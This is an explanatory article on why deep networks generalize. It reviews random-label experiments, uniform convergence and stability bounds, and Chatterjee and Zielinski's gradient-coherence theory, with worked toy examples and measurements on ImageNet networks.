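# Gradient-based explanations of generalization in deep learning, compared with features and circuits

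## Why is it surprising that deep networks generalize?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, control that arithmetic, and training means finding good values for them. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. The networks in everyday use mostly generalize, even though they have enough parameters to memorize their training data, and researchers still disagree about why.

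One family of answers concerns how the adjustments computed from different examples add up or cancel during training, and whether the result carries over to unseen data. Interpretability research instead describes the mechanisms inside a trained network.

### Gradient descent and the generalization gap

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. The per-example gradient is the direction and rate at which that loss changes as the parameters change. It has one entry per parameter, and together the entries point towards the steepest increase. Gradient descent averages these gradients over the m training examples and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

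wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/m) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

Here wₜ is the list of parameters after t steps, gᵢ is the gradient of example i at that point, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the commonly used version, averages over a small random batch at each step instead of the whole training set. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) points out that training examples interact only in the update, so learning one example can help with another only through that average.

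A toy example, smaller than one that Chatterjee and Zielinski use, shows most of the puzzle. A model with three weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its loss is half the squared error. It has two training examples, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the right answer for both is 1. With all weights at zero, the model outputs 0 on both, and the per-example gradients are (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −1). Their average is (−½, −½, −1), where the third entry is twice the size of the others because both examples contribute to it. One step with a learning rate of 2/3 moves the weights to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The model then outputs 1 on both examples, so the training loss is zero. On a new input, (0, 0, 1), whose right answer is also 1, it outputs 2/3, for a loss of about 0.06.

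The model is overparameterized (it has more parameters than training examples), so many other settings fit just as well. The weights (1, 1, 0) also give a training loss of zero, but they output 0 on the new input, for a loss of 0.5. These weights memorize the examples. They fit each example through a weight that the other does not use, so learning one does not help with the other. If the right answers had been any other two numbers a and b, the weights (a, b, 0) would have fit them too.

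The goal is a low population risk, which is the expected loss on new data from the distribution that produced the training set. That distribution is unknown, so practitioners estimate the risk on a held-out test set. The generalization gap is a model's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data, so test loss is training loss plus the gap. A small gap doesn't by itself make a model good, since the model can do equally badly on training data and new data.

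### The random-label experiments

The puzzle took its present form with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held out. They trained standard networks of 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters on the original data and on several altered copies, keeping the learning rate and other training settings the same. In one copy every label was random, so a dog might be labeled "airplane". In others they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, shuffled the pixels of all images in the same way, shuffled the pixels of each image differently, or replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise.

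The networks fitted all of it. The table gives their accuracies, where guessing would score 10%. The runs used no data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
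| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks also reached zero training error on random pixels, and began to converge sooner than on random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from each other more than photographs of the same class do. Zhang and colleagues report no test accuracy for the pixel experiments. With partly corrupted labels, the networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the share of corrupted labels grew. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20 percent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 percent on the test set, without retuning. With true labels, the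 same unregularized network reached 99.53 percent on the training set and 59.80 percent on the test set.

In these runs, the gap on real data is 14 percentage points for Inception and almost 50 for the plain networks. The puzzle is why Inception's gap grows to 90 points when only the labels change.

### Why the model class cannot be the explanation

Before these experiments, the standard account explained generalization in terms of the model class, the set of all functions that a network can compute under some setting of its weights. If the class is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability *every* function in it has nearly the same error on the training set as on fresh data. This property is called uniform convergence. It applies to whichever function training returns, so the explanation doesn't depend on the details of training. *Benign interpolation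 and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) presents the central theorem, which is that a class has this property exactly when its capacity, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data, is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as capacity shrinks.

A class that contains perfect fits to 50,000 random labels is far too flexible for such a guarantee to be useful. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, shows this almost by definition. It measures how well the best function in the class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels on the training inputs, averaged over labelings. If the network can match nearly all of the labels, the complexity is near its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound allows any error rate.

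Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical account can't be saved by assuming that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would stay close to true error. With random labels, true error has to be high, so training error would be high too, but it was close to zero.

Nor do explicit regularizers, the devices that penalize or hinder complicated fits, fill the hole. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent when Zhang and colleagues switched off augmentation and weight decay. On ImageNet the loss was larger, about 18 points, but 59.80 percent is still a long way from the 0.1 percent of guessing. And with dropout and weight decay switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 percent of random labels. (There was one exception. AlexNet with weight decay did fail to converge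 on random labels.)

In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues state the lesson as a test for any proposed explanation. A quantity that comes out the same on the real data and the randomized data cannot account for generalization, because the network generalizes only when trained on the real data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective posted ten years after the original, describes the "cautious optimism" of early 2016, when many theorists expected to find the sense in which trained networks are simple and to derive useful bounds from it. Its author admits that the title exaggerates, and a commenter objects that newer theories of very wide networks do not rely on class capacity.

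### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

Many theorists responded by restricting the class to networks with small weights, or to networks near their starting point, and applying uniform convergence to what was left. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested the resulting bounds on five-layer networks. They trained the networks on growing samples of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using SGD on one example at a time. Test error fell roughly as m to the power −0.43, where m is the number of examples, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m to the power 0.68. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting point when there was more data. They behaved better with larger batches.

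Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a cleverer restriction could help, and proved that in certain cases none can. In their simplest example, each input has a short part that carries the label and a very long part that is pure Gaussian noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient steps learns the short part correctly but also stores the noise from every training example. With the sizes they chose, the short part adds 4 to the right answer's score on any input. The noise part adds about 32 more on a training example but almost nothing on a fresh one, because fresh noise is almost unrelated to the stored noise. The classifier therefore does well on test data.

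If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example, the noise part contributes about −32, the total is negative, and the classifier gets every flipped example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped set is exactly as typical as the original. Uniform convergence therefore can't give a useful bound here, because it requires each function's error on *all* typical data sets to be close to its true error. It allows a small share of unusual data sets to be set aside, but they must be the same data sets for every function, and here each function has a bad data set of its own. Even if the class contains only classifiers that training actually produces, all with test error below some tiny ε, the best possible bound is at least 1 − ε, which is almost vacuous.

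Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a wide two-layer network trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified the whole set, even though its test error kept falling with more data. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training points, which weaken the bound but barely affect test error. Their proof covers only particular constructed problems and two-sided bounds, the kind that existing techniques produce. It doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization.

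Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that any of this calls for new theory. A polynomial of order 150 with a heavier penalty on its higher terms can also fit pure noise and still describe structured data sensibly, and a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10. Wilson prefers bounds that weigh individual functions instead of measuring the whole class. In the simplest of them, the risk of a function h exceeds its training error by at most

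Δ · √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples, Δ the range of the loss, δ the permitted chance of failure, and P(h) a weight that the analyst assigns to h before seeing the data. The size of the class appears nowhere. A network that compresses to a small file can receive a large P(h) and a useful guarantee, while a network that has stored 50,000 random labels cannot compress that far. Wilson cites bounds of this type that are informative for models with billions of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter show that related bounds, of the PAC-Bayes type, come out nearly empty in their examples, but an informative bound for one trained model and a failure on a constructed problem are compatible.

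Wilson seems right that generalization in deep networks is surprising from the standpoint of one tradition in learning theory, and that linear models show much of the same behavior. But the bound relies on the measured compressibility of the trained network. It does not explain why gradient descent finds a compressible network on real data, which is a question about training.

### Algorithmic stability

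A second classical tool, algorithmic stability, concerns the learning procedure instead of the model class. A procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the learned model. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses a strict version. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε on every possible input.

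A swapping argument shows that stability implies generalization. Suppose we replace one training example z with a fresh example z′ and train again. The new model has trained on z′, and z and z′ come from the same distribution, so the new model's loss on z′ equals, on average, the old model's training loss. By stability, the two models' losses on z′ differ by at most ε. The old model never saw z′, so its loss on z′ is, on average, the population risk. The expected training loss and the expected population risk therefore differ by at most ε.

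Hardt and colleagues applied this to SGD by comparing two runs on data sets that differ in a single example. Each step has only a 1/n chance of drawing that example, so the runs drift apart slowly. For smooth convex (bowl-shaped) losses and small enough steps, they showed that ε is at most 2L²/n times the sum of all step sizes, where L is an upper bound on the length of any per-example gradient. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, they needed shrinking steps and a limited number of passes over the data.

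Zhang and colleagues' experiments are also a problem for this argument. Uniform stability is a worst case over all data sets, so it doesn't depend on whether the labels are meaningful, and a network that memorizes random labels after many passes is plainly not stable in that sense. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that if few steps were the whole explanation, the best advice would be "Train in no time, generalize perfectly!" An untrained network does have a generalization gap of zero on average, but it is useless. A theory has to explain why a network trained for long enough to memorize noise still generalizes on real data.

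The same training procedure can memorize noise, so a guarantee that held for every data set would also hold for noise. A guarantee that ignores the data therefore cannot be enough, whether it concerns the hypothesis class or the algorithm. Weaker notions of stability depend on the data, and the weakest is equivalent to generalization, but theorists have found it hard to use. Chatterjee and Zielinski propose that agreement between per-example gradients, or gradient coherence, determines how stable training is on a given data set.

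### Explaining the process and explaining the product

All of this concerns how a network learns, which is a separate question from what it has learned. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that philosophers similarly distinguish opacity about how a model learned from opacity about what it learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the study of training to physics and the study of trained mechanisms to biology.

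A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. For example, an image classifier might have a direction along which its activations shift whenever the picture contains fur.

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit might combine features for fur, a snout and floppy ears into a feature for a dog's head. Both terms are still informal, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems.

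The word "gradient" can mislead because gradient-based explanations of generalization and interpretability research use it differently. The explanations of generalization use gradients with respect to the parameters, which measure how the loss on a fixed example would change if the network changed. Saliency maps, the heat maps that highlight influential pixels in a photograph, use gradients with respect to the input, which measure how a fixed network's output would change if a pixel changed. A saliency map can help show what a trained network responds to in one image, but it contains no information about how training on one example affected the loss on another.

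### Three things to explain

"Why do deep networks generalize?" combines questions that need separate answers. Chatterjee and Zielinski distinguish two of them. The first is what property of a data set makes the generalization gap small for real labels and large for random ones, when the network and training settings stay the same. The second is why training finds one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. In the toy case above, gradient descent reached (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) rather than the memorizing weights (1, 1, 0), which also fit perfectly. Researchers call a tendency to favor some fitting solutions over others the implicit bias of the training algorithm.

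Interpretability adds an account of what the network learns, meaning which features it represents and which circuits use them. The generalization gap doesn't determine this, since two networks with the same gap may rely on different properties of the input. Even a network with a huge gap can learn something about its inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks pre-trained to memorize entirely random labels for CIFAR-10 images and then trained further on fresh images. The pre-training often helped with the new task, which shows that the networks had learned something about the images, though under some conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

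## How could agreement between gradients make a network generalize?

Like neural networks, decision trees can memorize random data yet generalize on real data, but in their case this is not usually considered mysterious. A decision tree classifies an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The training algorithm repeatedly splits the training set into groups of similar examples, and where it finds no similarity, it eventually gives each example its own leaf. On random labels it therefore grows a much larger tree, which is useless on new data. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that gradient descent similarly fits patterns that many examples share if there are any, and otherwise fits the examples one by one.

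### The coherent gradients hypothesis

Training examples interact only through the averaged gradient, so whatever picks out shared patterns has to work through it. Chatterjee assumes that similar examples have similar gradients, at least in some components. When the gradients are averaged, the components that agree add up, while the others stay small or cancel. The parameters move in proportion to the average gradient, so they move furthest in the directions that reduce the loss on many examples at once.

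Suppose there are two equally good ways to fit example a, using separate parts of the network. The gradient of a is then the sum of two perpendicular pieces of about the same length. The same goes for example b, and one of the two pieces is common to both. The total gradient is

g = (piece only for a) + 2 · (shared piece) + (piece only for b)

For either example alone, the two ways of fitting it are equally good, but both examples together change the network twice as much in the shared way.

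Agreement between gradients is linked to generalization through algorithmic stability. Replacing one training example hardly affects the weights' movement along a direction that hundreds of examples support, but it eliminates movement along a direction that only that example supports. Chatterjee extends this to the whole of training by induction. The initial weights don't depend on the data, so two runs whose training sets differ in one example start from the same weights. Updates along widely shared directions keep the runs close together, so their next gradients are similar too, while updates along poorly supported directions push the runs apart, and the difference carries over into every later step.

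Chatterjee and Zielinski developed the hypothesis into a theory of gradient coherence. They point out that the simple argument assumes per-example gradients of similar length. Once the network has fitted an example, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing, so a smaller group of unfitted examples dominates the average and the updates become less stable. This would explain why stopping training early often helps. The theory would also explain why weight decay helps. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, so only a direction supported by many examples overcomes the pull.

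On this account, stability cannot increase during training. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore predict that the generalization gap cannot shrink during training if the learning rate is small enough, and they say that a violation would indicate a limitation of the theory. Grokking, in which a network performs well on held-out data only long after it has fit the training data, is an obvious candidate for such a violation.

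### The six-feature example

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the theory with the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆. The loss is half the squared error, and all weights start at zero. They train the model on the first four examples of each data set below and hold out the fifth.

| Example | "Real" input | "Random" input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
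| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (held out) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each of the first five features is useful for only one example. The sixth feature equals the right answer on every real example but is always zero in the random set.

The gradient for an example with input x and right answer y is −(y − w·x)x, which is minus the error times the input. When all weights are zero, the error is y. In examples where y is −1, the sixth feature is also negative, so the two signs cancel and all the gradients point the same way along that feature.

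| | "Real" gradient | "Random" gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Example 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Example 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Example 4 | (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0) |
| Average | (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, 0, −1) | (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, 0, 0) |

On the real set, the average gradient is four times as large in the shared component as in any other. By symmetry, the four training errors stay equal in size throughout training, so the gradients shrink but keep their directions. The sixth weight therefore moves four times as far as each of the first four. The model fits the training set when w₁ + w₆ = 1, which gives final weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8). On the held-out example it outputs −0.8 instead of −1, for a loss of 0.02.

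On the random set, training ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The model has memorized the training set and outputs 0 on the held-out example, for a loss of 0.5. The same weights would also fit the real training set perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't end up there, because the weight on the shared feature removes most of the error before the other weights have moved far. Training is also faster on the real set, where each step reduces the remaining error by 12.5 percent at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 2.5 percent on the random set.

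We can test stability by replacing example 4 with example 5 in the training set and training again. On the real data, the sixth weight is still 0.8, and the new model's loss on example 4, which it was not trained on, is 0.02. On the random data, the loss on example 4 rises from zero to 0.5. In both cases the increase equals the generalization gap. The swapping argument for stability implies that the two are always equal on average.

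### Deriving α

To apply this to a real network, one needs a number for how well the gradients agree. Chatterjee and Zielinski get theirs by asking how much one small step reduces the loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i and g the average gradient. To first order, a change in the weights changes the loss by the dot product of the gradient and that change. The step −ηg therefore reduces the average loss by about

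g · ηg = η|g|²

Since g is the average of the per-example gradients gᵢ, |g|² equals the average of gᵢ·gⱼ over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. Each dot product measures how much a step on example i reduces the loss on example j. But the average has no natural scale, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes it, so a value of 17.5 could mean good or bad agreement.

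Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore compare it with an ideal case in which every example could take its own step, −ηgᵢ, without regard to the others. The average reduction would then be η times the average of |gᵢ|². Dividing the real reduction by the ideal one gives

α = |g|² / (average of |gᵢ|²)

The learning rate and any rescaling of the loss cancel. α can't exceed 1, because the average of |gᵢ|² exceeds |g|² by the average squared distance of the per-example gradients from their mean, which is never negative. α equals 1 only if all the gradients are identical. It is 0 when the average gradient is zero, for example at the end of training, when any further improvement on one example would make others worse.

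If the m gradients in a sample are orthogonal (perpendicular to each other), gᵢ·gⱼ is zero for every pair of different examples. Of the m² pairs, only the m pairs of an example with itself contribute. Then |g|² is 1/m times the average of |gᵢ|², so α is 1/m, however long the individual gradients are. This is the case when the network fits each example independently. Multiplying α by m makes it easier to interpret, as the number of examples, itself included, that an average example helps in one step. This number is 1 for orthogonal gradients and m for identical ones.

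In the real set, each gradient has a squared length of 1 + 1 = 2, and the average gradient has a squared length of 4 · (1/16) + 1 = 5/4. So α is 5/8, and each example helps 4 · 5/8 = 2.5 examples. It helps itself fully and each of the other three half as much, because half of its squared length lies in the shared component. In the random set, each gradient has a squared length of 1 and the average gradient has a squared length of 1/4, so α is 1/4 and each example helps only itself.

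More generally, suppose every gradient consists of the same shared component plus a private component of fixed length, with all of these components orthogonal to each other. If the shared component makes up a fraction f of the squared length, then

α = (1/m) · [1 + (m − 1)f]

With f = 1/2 and m = 4 this gives 5/8 again. With many more examples of the same kind, α would fall towards 1/2 on the real set and towards 0 on the random set. Measured coherence therefore tends to be too high in small samples (α is always 1 for a single example), so comparisons between data sets need samples of the same size.

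"Coherence" can also refer to agreement between successive training steps, rather than the agreement between examples within a step that α measures. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) defines this coherence as the fraction of the available first-order decrease in loss that the optimizer achieved over a window of steps. One can compute it from an ordinary loss curve, without per-example gradients. The two measures can differ when the loss surface is curved.

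### The generalization theorem

The formal version of the stability argument builds on the two-run comparison that Hardt and colleagues used. At each step the distance between the two sets of weights can grow for two reasons. The runs are already at slightly different points, so even the examples that they share produce slightly different gradients. And if the current batch happens to contain the replaced example, the runs take different steps because of it. Hardt and colleagues limited this second effect using only the maximum gradient length, which is the same for real and random data. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead use the expected difference between the gradients of two random examples, which is small when coherence is high. Their theorem states that after T steps

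|expected gap| ≤ (L²/m) · Σₜ ηₜ · √(2(1 − αₜ₋₁)) · (1 + ηₜ₊₁β)(1 + ηₜ₊₂β) … (1 + η_Tβ)

Here m is the number of training examples, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and αₜ₋₁ is the coherence just before that step, measured over the whole data distribution. L is again the upper limit on gradient length. It is squared because it limits both the size of each disturbance and how much a difference in weights can change the loss. β limits how fast the gradients change as the weights change.

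The bound shrinks with more training examples because a batch is then less likely to contain the replaced example. A larger batch is more likely to contain that example but also dilutes its effect. The two changes cancel out, so the theorem also covers full-batch training, unlike Hardt and colleagues' argument. Larger steps and longer training both weaken the guarantee. A step with an α of 1 adds nothing to the sum, because replacing one example with another makes no difference when all gradients are the same.

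Early coherence matters more because of the long product at the end of the bound. The product describes how much a difference between the runs can grow during the rest of training, and an early difference has more steps in which to grow. If ηβ is 0.1 and training lasts 100 steps, the bound multiplies a difference at the first step by about 12,500 and one at the last step by 1.

The theorem is useless as a numerical guarantee, and Chatterjee and Zielinski call it "extremely loose". The product grows exponentially with the length of training, and the coherence term only matters when α is close to 1. In the six-feature example, that term would be about 0.87 for the real set and 1.22 for the random set, although the actual gaps differ by a factor of 25. For a large image network, α is mostly below 0.001 on both real and random data, so the term is practically √2 for both. Litman and Guo (2026),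 in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, add that stability bounds rely on global limits such as L and β, which are not available for nonconvex losses. Their own version uses quantities from the actual training path. In it, shared signal grows in proportion to training time, while the noise from random batches grows only with the square root of that time.

The proof also has a gap. It uses a bound on the difference between two gradients that holds when both examples are independent of the current weights. The replacement example is independent of them, but the original isn't once training has used it. For instance, a network that has memorized its training set could have gradients close to zero on that set but large, similar gradients on fresh data. α over the distribution would then be near 1, and the theorem's estimate of the disturbance would be close to zero, even though the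 gradients of the original and replacement examples would be far apart. The theorem is better read as a sketch of how coherence could produce stability than as an established guarantee.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) derives a related bound in a different way. It limits the generalization gap by the "incoherence" of gradients, which is roughly how much the batch gradients from different subsets of the data disagree. The bound applies to a version of SGD that adds random noise to each update, so it doesn't directly cover the networks in the random-label experiments.

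Even if the theorem held exactly, it would show only that coherence leads to stability, and a model can generalize without coherence. After little or no training, the generalization gap is close to zero whatever the gradients look like. A model with few parameters and many examples can also generalize with low coherence. Chatterjee and Zielinski fitted a straight line to 100 points, which are too many for its two parameters to memorize. When the points were very noisy, each example helped at most five others, compared with 40 when there was little noise.

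### Does coherence only redescribe generalization?

Explaining generalization by coherence is partly circular if "coherent" means that learning one example helps with others. But α describes a single step and can be computed from the training set alone, while the generalization gap concerns unseen data after the whole run. The theory also implies that changing how gradient descent combines the gradients should change how well the network generalizes. Experimenters can test this by replacing the usual average with one that ignores outliers.

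Conversely, high coherence in one part of a network does not guarantee that this part has learned anything general. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe a small network with two hidden neurons. One receives the shared sixth feature, while the other receives only the private features and so can only memorize. Yet the weight from each neuron to the output has an α of 1 throughout training.

A harder version of the objection is about why real data should produce aligned gradients in a given architecture. The answer is trivial in the six-feature example, because the gradient is just the input times an error. Two gradients overlap there because their inputs share a feature, which Chatterjee and Zielinski put in by hand. In a deep network, the overlap also depends on the architecture and the current weights, and nobody can tell from two photographs whether their gradients will agree.

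Chatterjee replies that similarity itself develops during training. A randomly initialized network already treats some inputs alike, such as two images that differ only in the brightness of a few pixels, though not necessarily an image and a shifted copy of it. This initial similarity has little to do with the task, but training gradually "bootstraps" one that does. The architecture presumably matters too. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a shifted copy can produce much the same gradient on those weights, which isn't true of a fully connected network.

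Chatterjee couldn't say which examples a network treats as similar at a given moment, so he tested the idea indirectly by adding wrong labels to MNIST. Wrong labels should make examples less alike, however similarity is defined. For m gradients of equal length, the squared length of their sum is proportional to m if they are orthogonal and to m² if they are identical, so the loss should fall more slowly as agreement drops. Training did slow as he added noise, and within each noisy data set the network learned the correctly labeled examples first. This supports the link between shared structure and the speed of learning, but doesn't show what that structure is.

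A second reply is that how easy an example is to learn depends on the other examples in the training set. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet eight times, stopping at 50 percent training accuracy. About 252,000 images were classified correctly every time ("super easy") and about 249,000 incorrectly every time ("super hard"). They then trained another network, AlexNet, on one image at a time, using 500 images from each group. The super easy images took 43.12 steps to learn on average and the super hard ones 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the theory, which says that the easy images were easy because the network was also training on others like them.

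The images that were easy for ResNet-50 were also easy for AlexNet, which suggests that much of the shared structure comes from the data. It can't all come from the data, because other researchers have constructed "adversarial" initializations from which the same network fits the same training set but generalizes worse. Chatterjee suggests that such a starting point makes similar examples look different to the network, so that it has to fit them case by case. That is plausible, but it means coherence depends on the combination of data, architecture and current weights, and the theory doesn't predict which combinations will have it. Chatterjee and Zielinski concede that how generalization depends on architecture "require[s] further work".

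They also can't fully explain how coherence changes during training. It typically starts low, rises to a peak and falls again. The fall is easy to explain, because fitted examples have almost no gradient. If only a fraction p of the examples still have a gradient, α drops to p times its value among those examples. They call the rise "harder to explain", and it happens on random data too, so it needn't reflect any shared pattern. In one of their examples, a model with a single weight w has to output 3 for an input of 2 and 9 for an input of 1. The first requires w = 1.5 and the second w = 9, but both gradients push w up until it reaches 1.5. Starting from w = −10, α is about 0.85. It reaches 1 at w = −1, where both gradients equal −10, and then falls to 0 at w = 3, where they are 6 and −6.

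Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objects that the intuition behind coherent gradients holds only at the very start of training, before difficult examples come to dominate the gradient. He trained a network with one hidden layer on artificial data with two classes of 15 clusters each. The loss on atypical examples rose at first, which suggests that their gradients opposed those of the majority. By about the sixth step, the atypical examples made up as much of the total loss as the typical ones. Individual neurons then began to separate clusters within a class, and some clusters moved against their own gradients. When he made the data less noisy, which left fewer atypical examples, neurons did not separate the clusters in this way, and test accuracy was between 80 and 84 percent instead of 96.1. The examples that disagreed with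 the majority seem to have helped the network generalize, which does not fit easily with the theory's view of poorly shared directions as mainly a source of memorization. However, the experiment used one small network and synthetic data, and the theory allows early steps to matter most.

The theory describes how shared structure could lead to generalization, but it assumes the shared structure rather than explaining it. To explain why two photographs of dogs have overlapping gradients in a particular network, we would need to know which properties of the photographs the network responds to, and how that changes as it learns.

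## Do gradients agree more on real data than on random data?

The theory of gradient coherence predicts that, for the same network and training settings, gradients agree more on real data than on random data. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by running an experiment like that of Zhang and colleagues and measuring α during training.

### ResNet-50 on photographs and on noise

They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a copy of ImageNet with every image replaced by Gaussian noise. Both runs used SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and batches of 4,096, without momentum, weight decay or dropout. Each time the training loss fell by 1 percent from its previous low, they saved the network and measured α on 50,000 training examples and on 50,000 held-out ones. They report coherence as mα, the number of examples that an average example helps.

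ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which rescales the activations using statistics of the current batch. An example's gradient then depends on the rest of its batch, so there is no per-example gradient in the strict sense. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead measured the coherence α_B between the gradients of whole batches of size k, and worked back to

α = α_B / (k − (k − 1)α_B)

On AlexNet without batch normalization, where they could also measure α directly, the two methods gave almost identical results.

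Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only the one trained on photographs generalized. On photographs, mα started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few epochs (passes through the training set), stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and ended near 1 again. On noise, mα usually stayed below 5, and an average example helped only one or two others.

Even at their peak agreement, the gradients on photographs agree very weakly. With 50,000 examples, an mα of 40 means that α is 0.0008. On average, a step on one image reduces the loss on another by about 0.08 percent as much as it reduces the loss on the image itself. These small effects add up only because there are so many images, and in a sample twice as large, mα would roughly double.

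Chatterjee and Zielinski found similar differences with random labels instead of noise images, and with smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one random-label run, they scaled all batch gradients to the same length and coherence was still much higher on real data, so unequal gradient lengths don't seem to explain the difference.

Their plots leave out the first few steps, when an example can help thousands of others even on pure noise. An untrained network can start with a loss above 6.9, the loss from giving all 1,000 classes equal probability. At first, every example pushes the network towards more sensible outputs, and the test loss falls too. Examples in a random data set therefore have something in common that gradient descent can learn, though the network soon learns all of it.

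### AlexNet also looks coherent on noise

When Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced ResNet-50 with AlexNet and used a learning rate of 0.01, mα on noise images rose to 40. That is as high as ResNet-50's peak on photographs, and it lasted much longer than the initial burst. As predicted, AlexNet's peak on photographs was still higher, at more than twice that level, and came earlier in training. But a network that was memorizing noise had reached a level of coherence that accompanied generalization in another network.

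They responded by measuring each layer separately. In AlexNet's first layer, mα was about 1 on noise, so each image was pushing those weights in its own direction. It was much higher on photographs. In the last, fully connected layers, coherence was about the same on both data sets. The value for the whole network is a weighted average of the layers,

α = f₁α₁ + f₂α₂ + … + f_Lα_L

where f is each layer's share of the average squared gradient length. Layers with large, similar gradients can therefore hide a layer that memorizes.

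The small network with two hidden neurons from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. When it trains on the random six-feature set, the first layer fits each example separately and has an α of 1/4, while the second layer still has an α of 1. At the start, when all weights are equal, each layer accounts for half of the squared gradient length, so the whole network has an α of 5/8, the same as the plain linear model on the real set.

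The breakdown only partly reconciles the anomaly with the theory. It identifies a layer where AlexNet fits noise images one by one, as the theory requires. But Chatterjee and Zielinski looked for that layer after seeing the anomaly, and the theory has no rule for choosing which layer matters. The first layer is a natural candidate when the pixels are random. With real photographs and random labels, the later layers would be a better guess, since the study of random-label pre-training found that those layers became too specialized.

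The anomaly seems to be more a failure of the measure than of the idea. Still, the generalization theorem uses the whole-network α, which Chatterjee and Zielinski themselves call "a blunt instrument". They suggest "minimum coherence cuts", the least coherent set of components that separates input from output, but leave this as an open problem. Unless they fix a measure in advance, almost any high value on random data could be explained away by finding one incoherent layer.

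### Other early measures

α was one of several measures of gradient agreement that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2020, mostly using image networks that are small by current standards. The table applies them to the first training step in the six-feature example, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and g is the average gradient.

| Measure | Definition | "Real" set | "Random" set |
|---|---|---|---|
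| α | \|g\|² / average of \|gᵢ\|² | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Sign stiffness | average sign of gᵢ·gⱼ, for i ≠ j | 1 | 0 |
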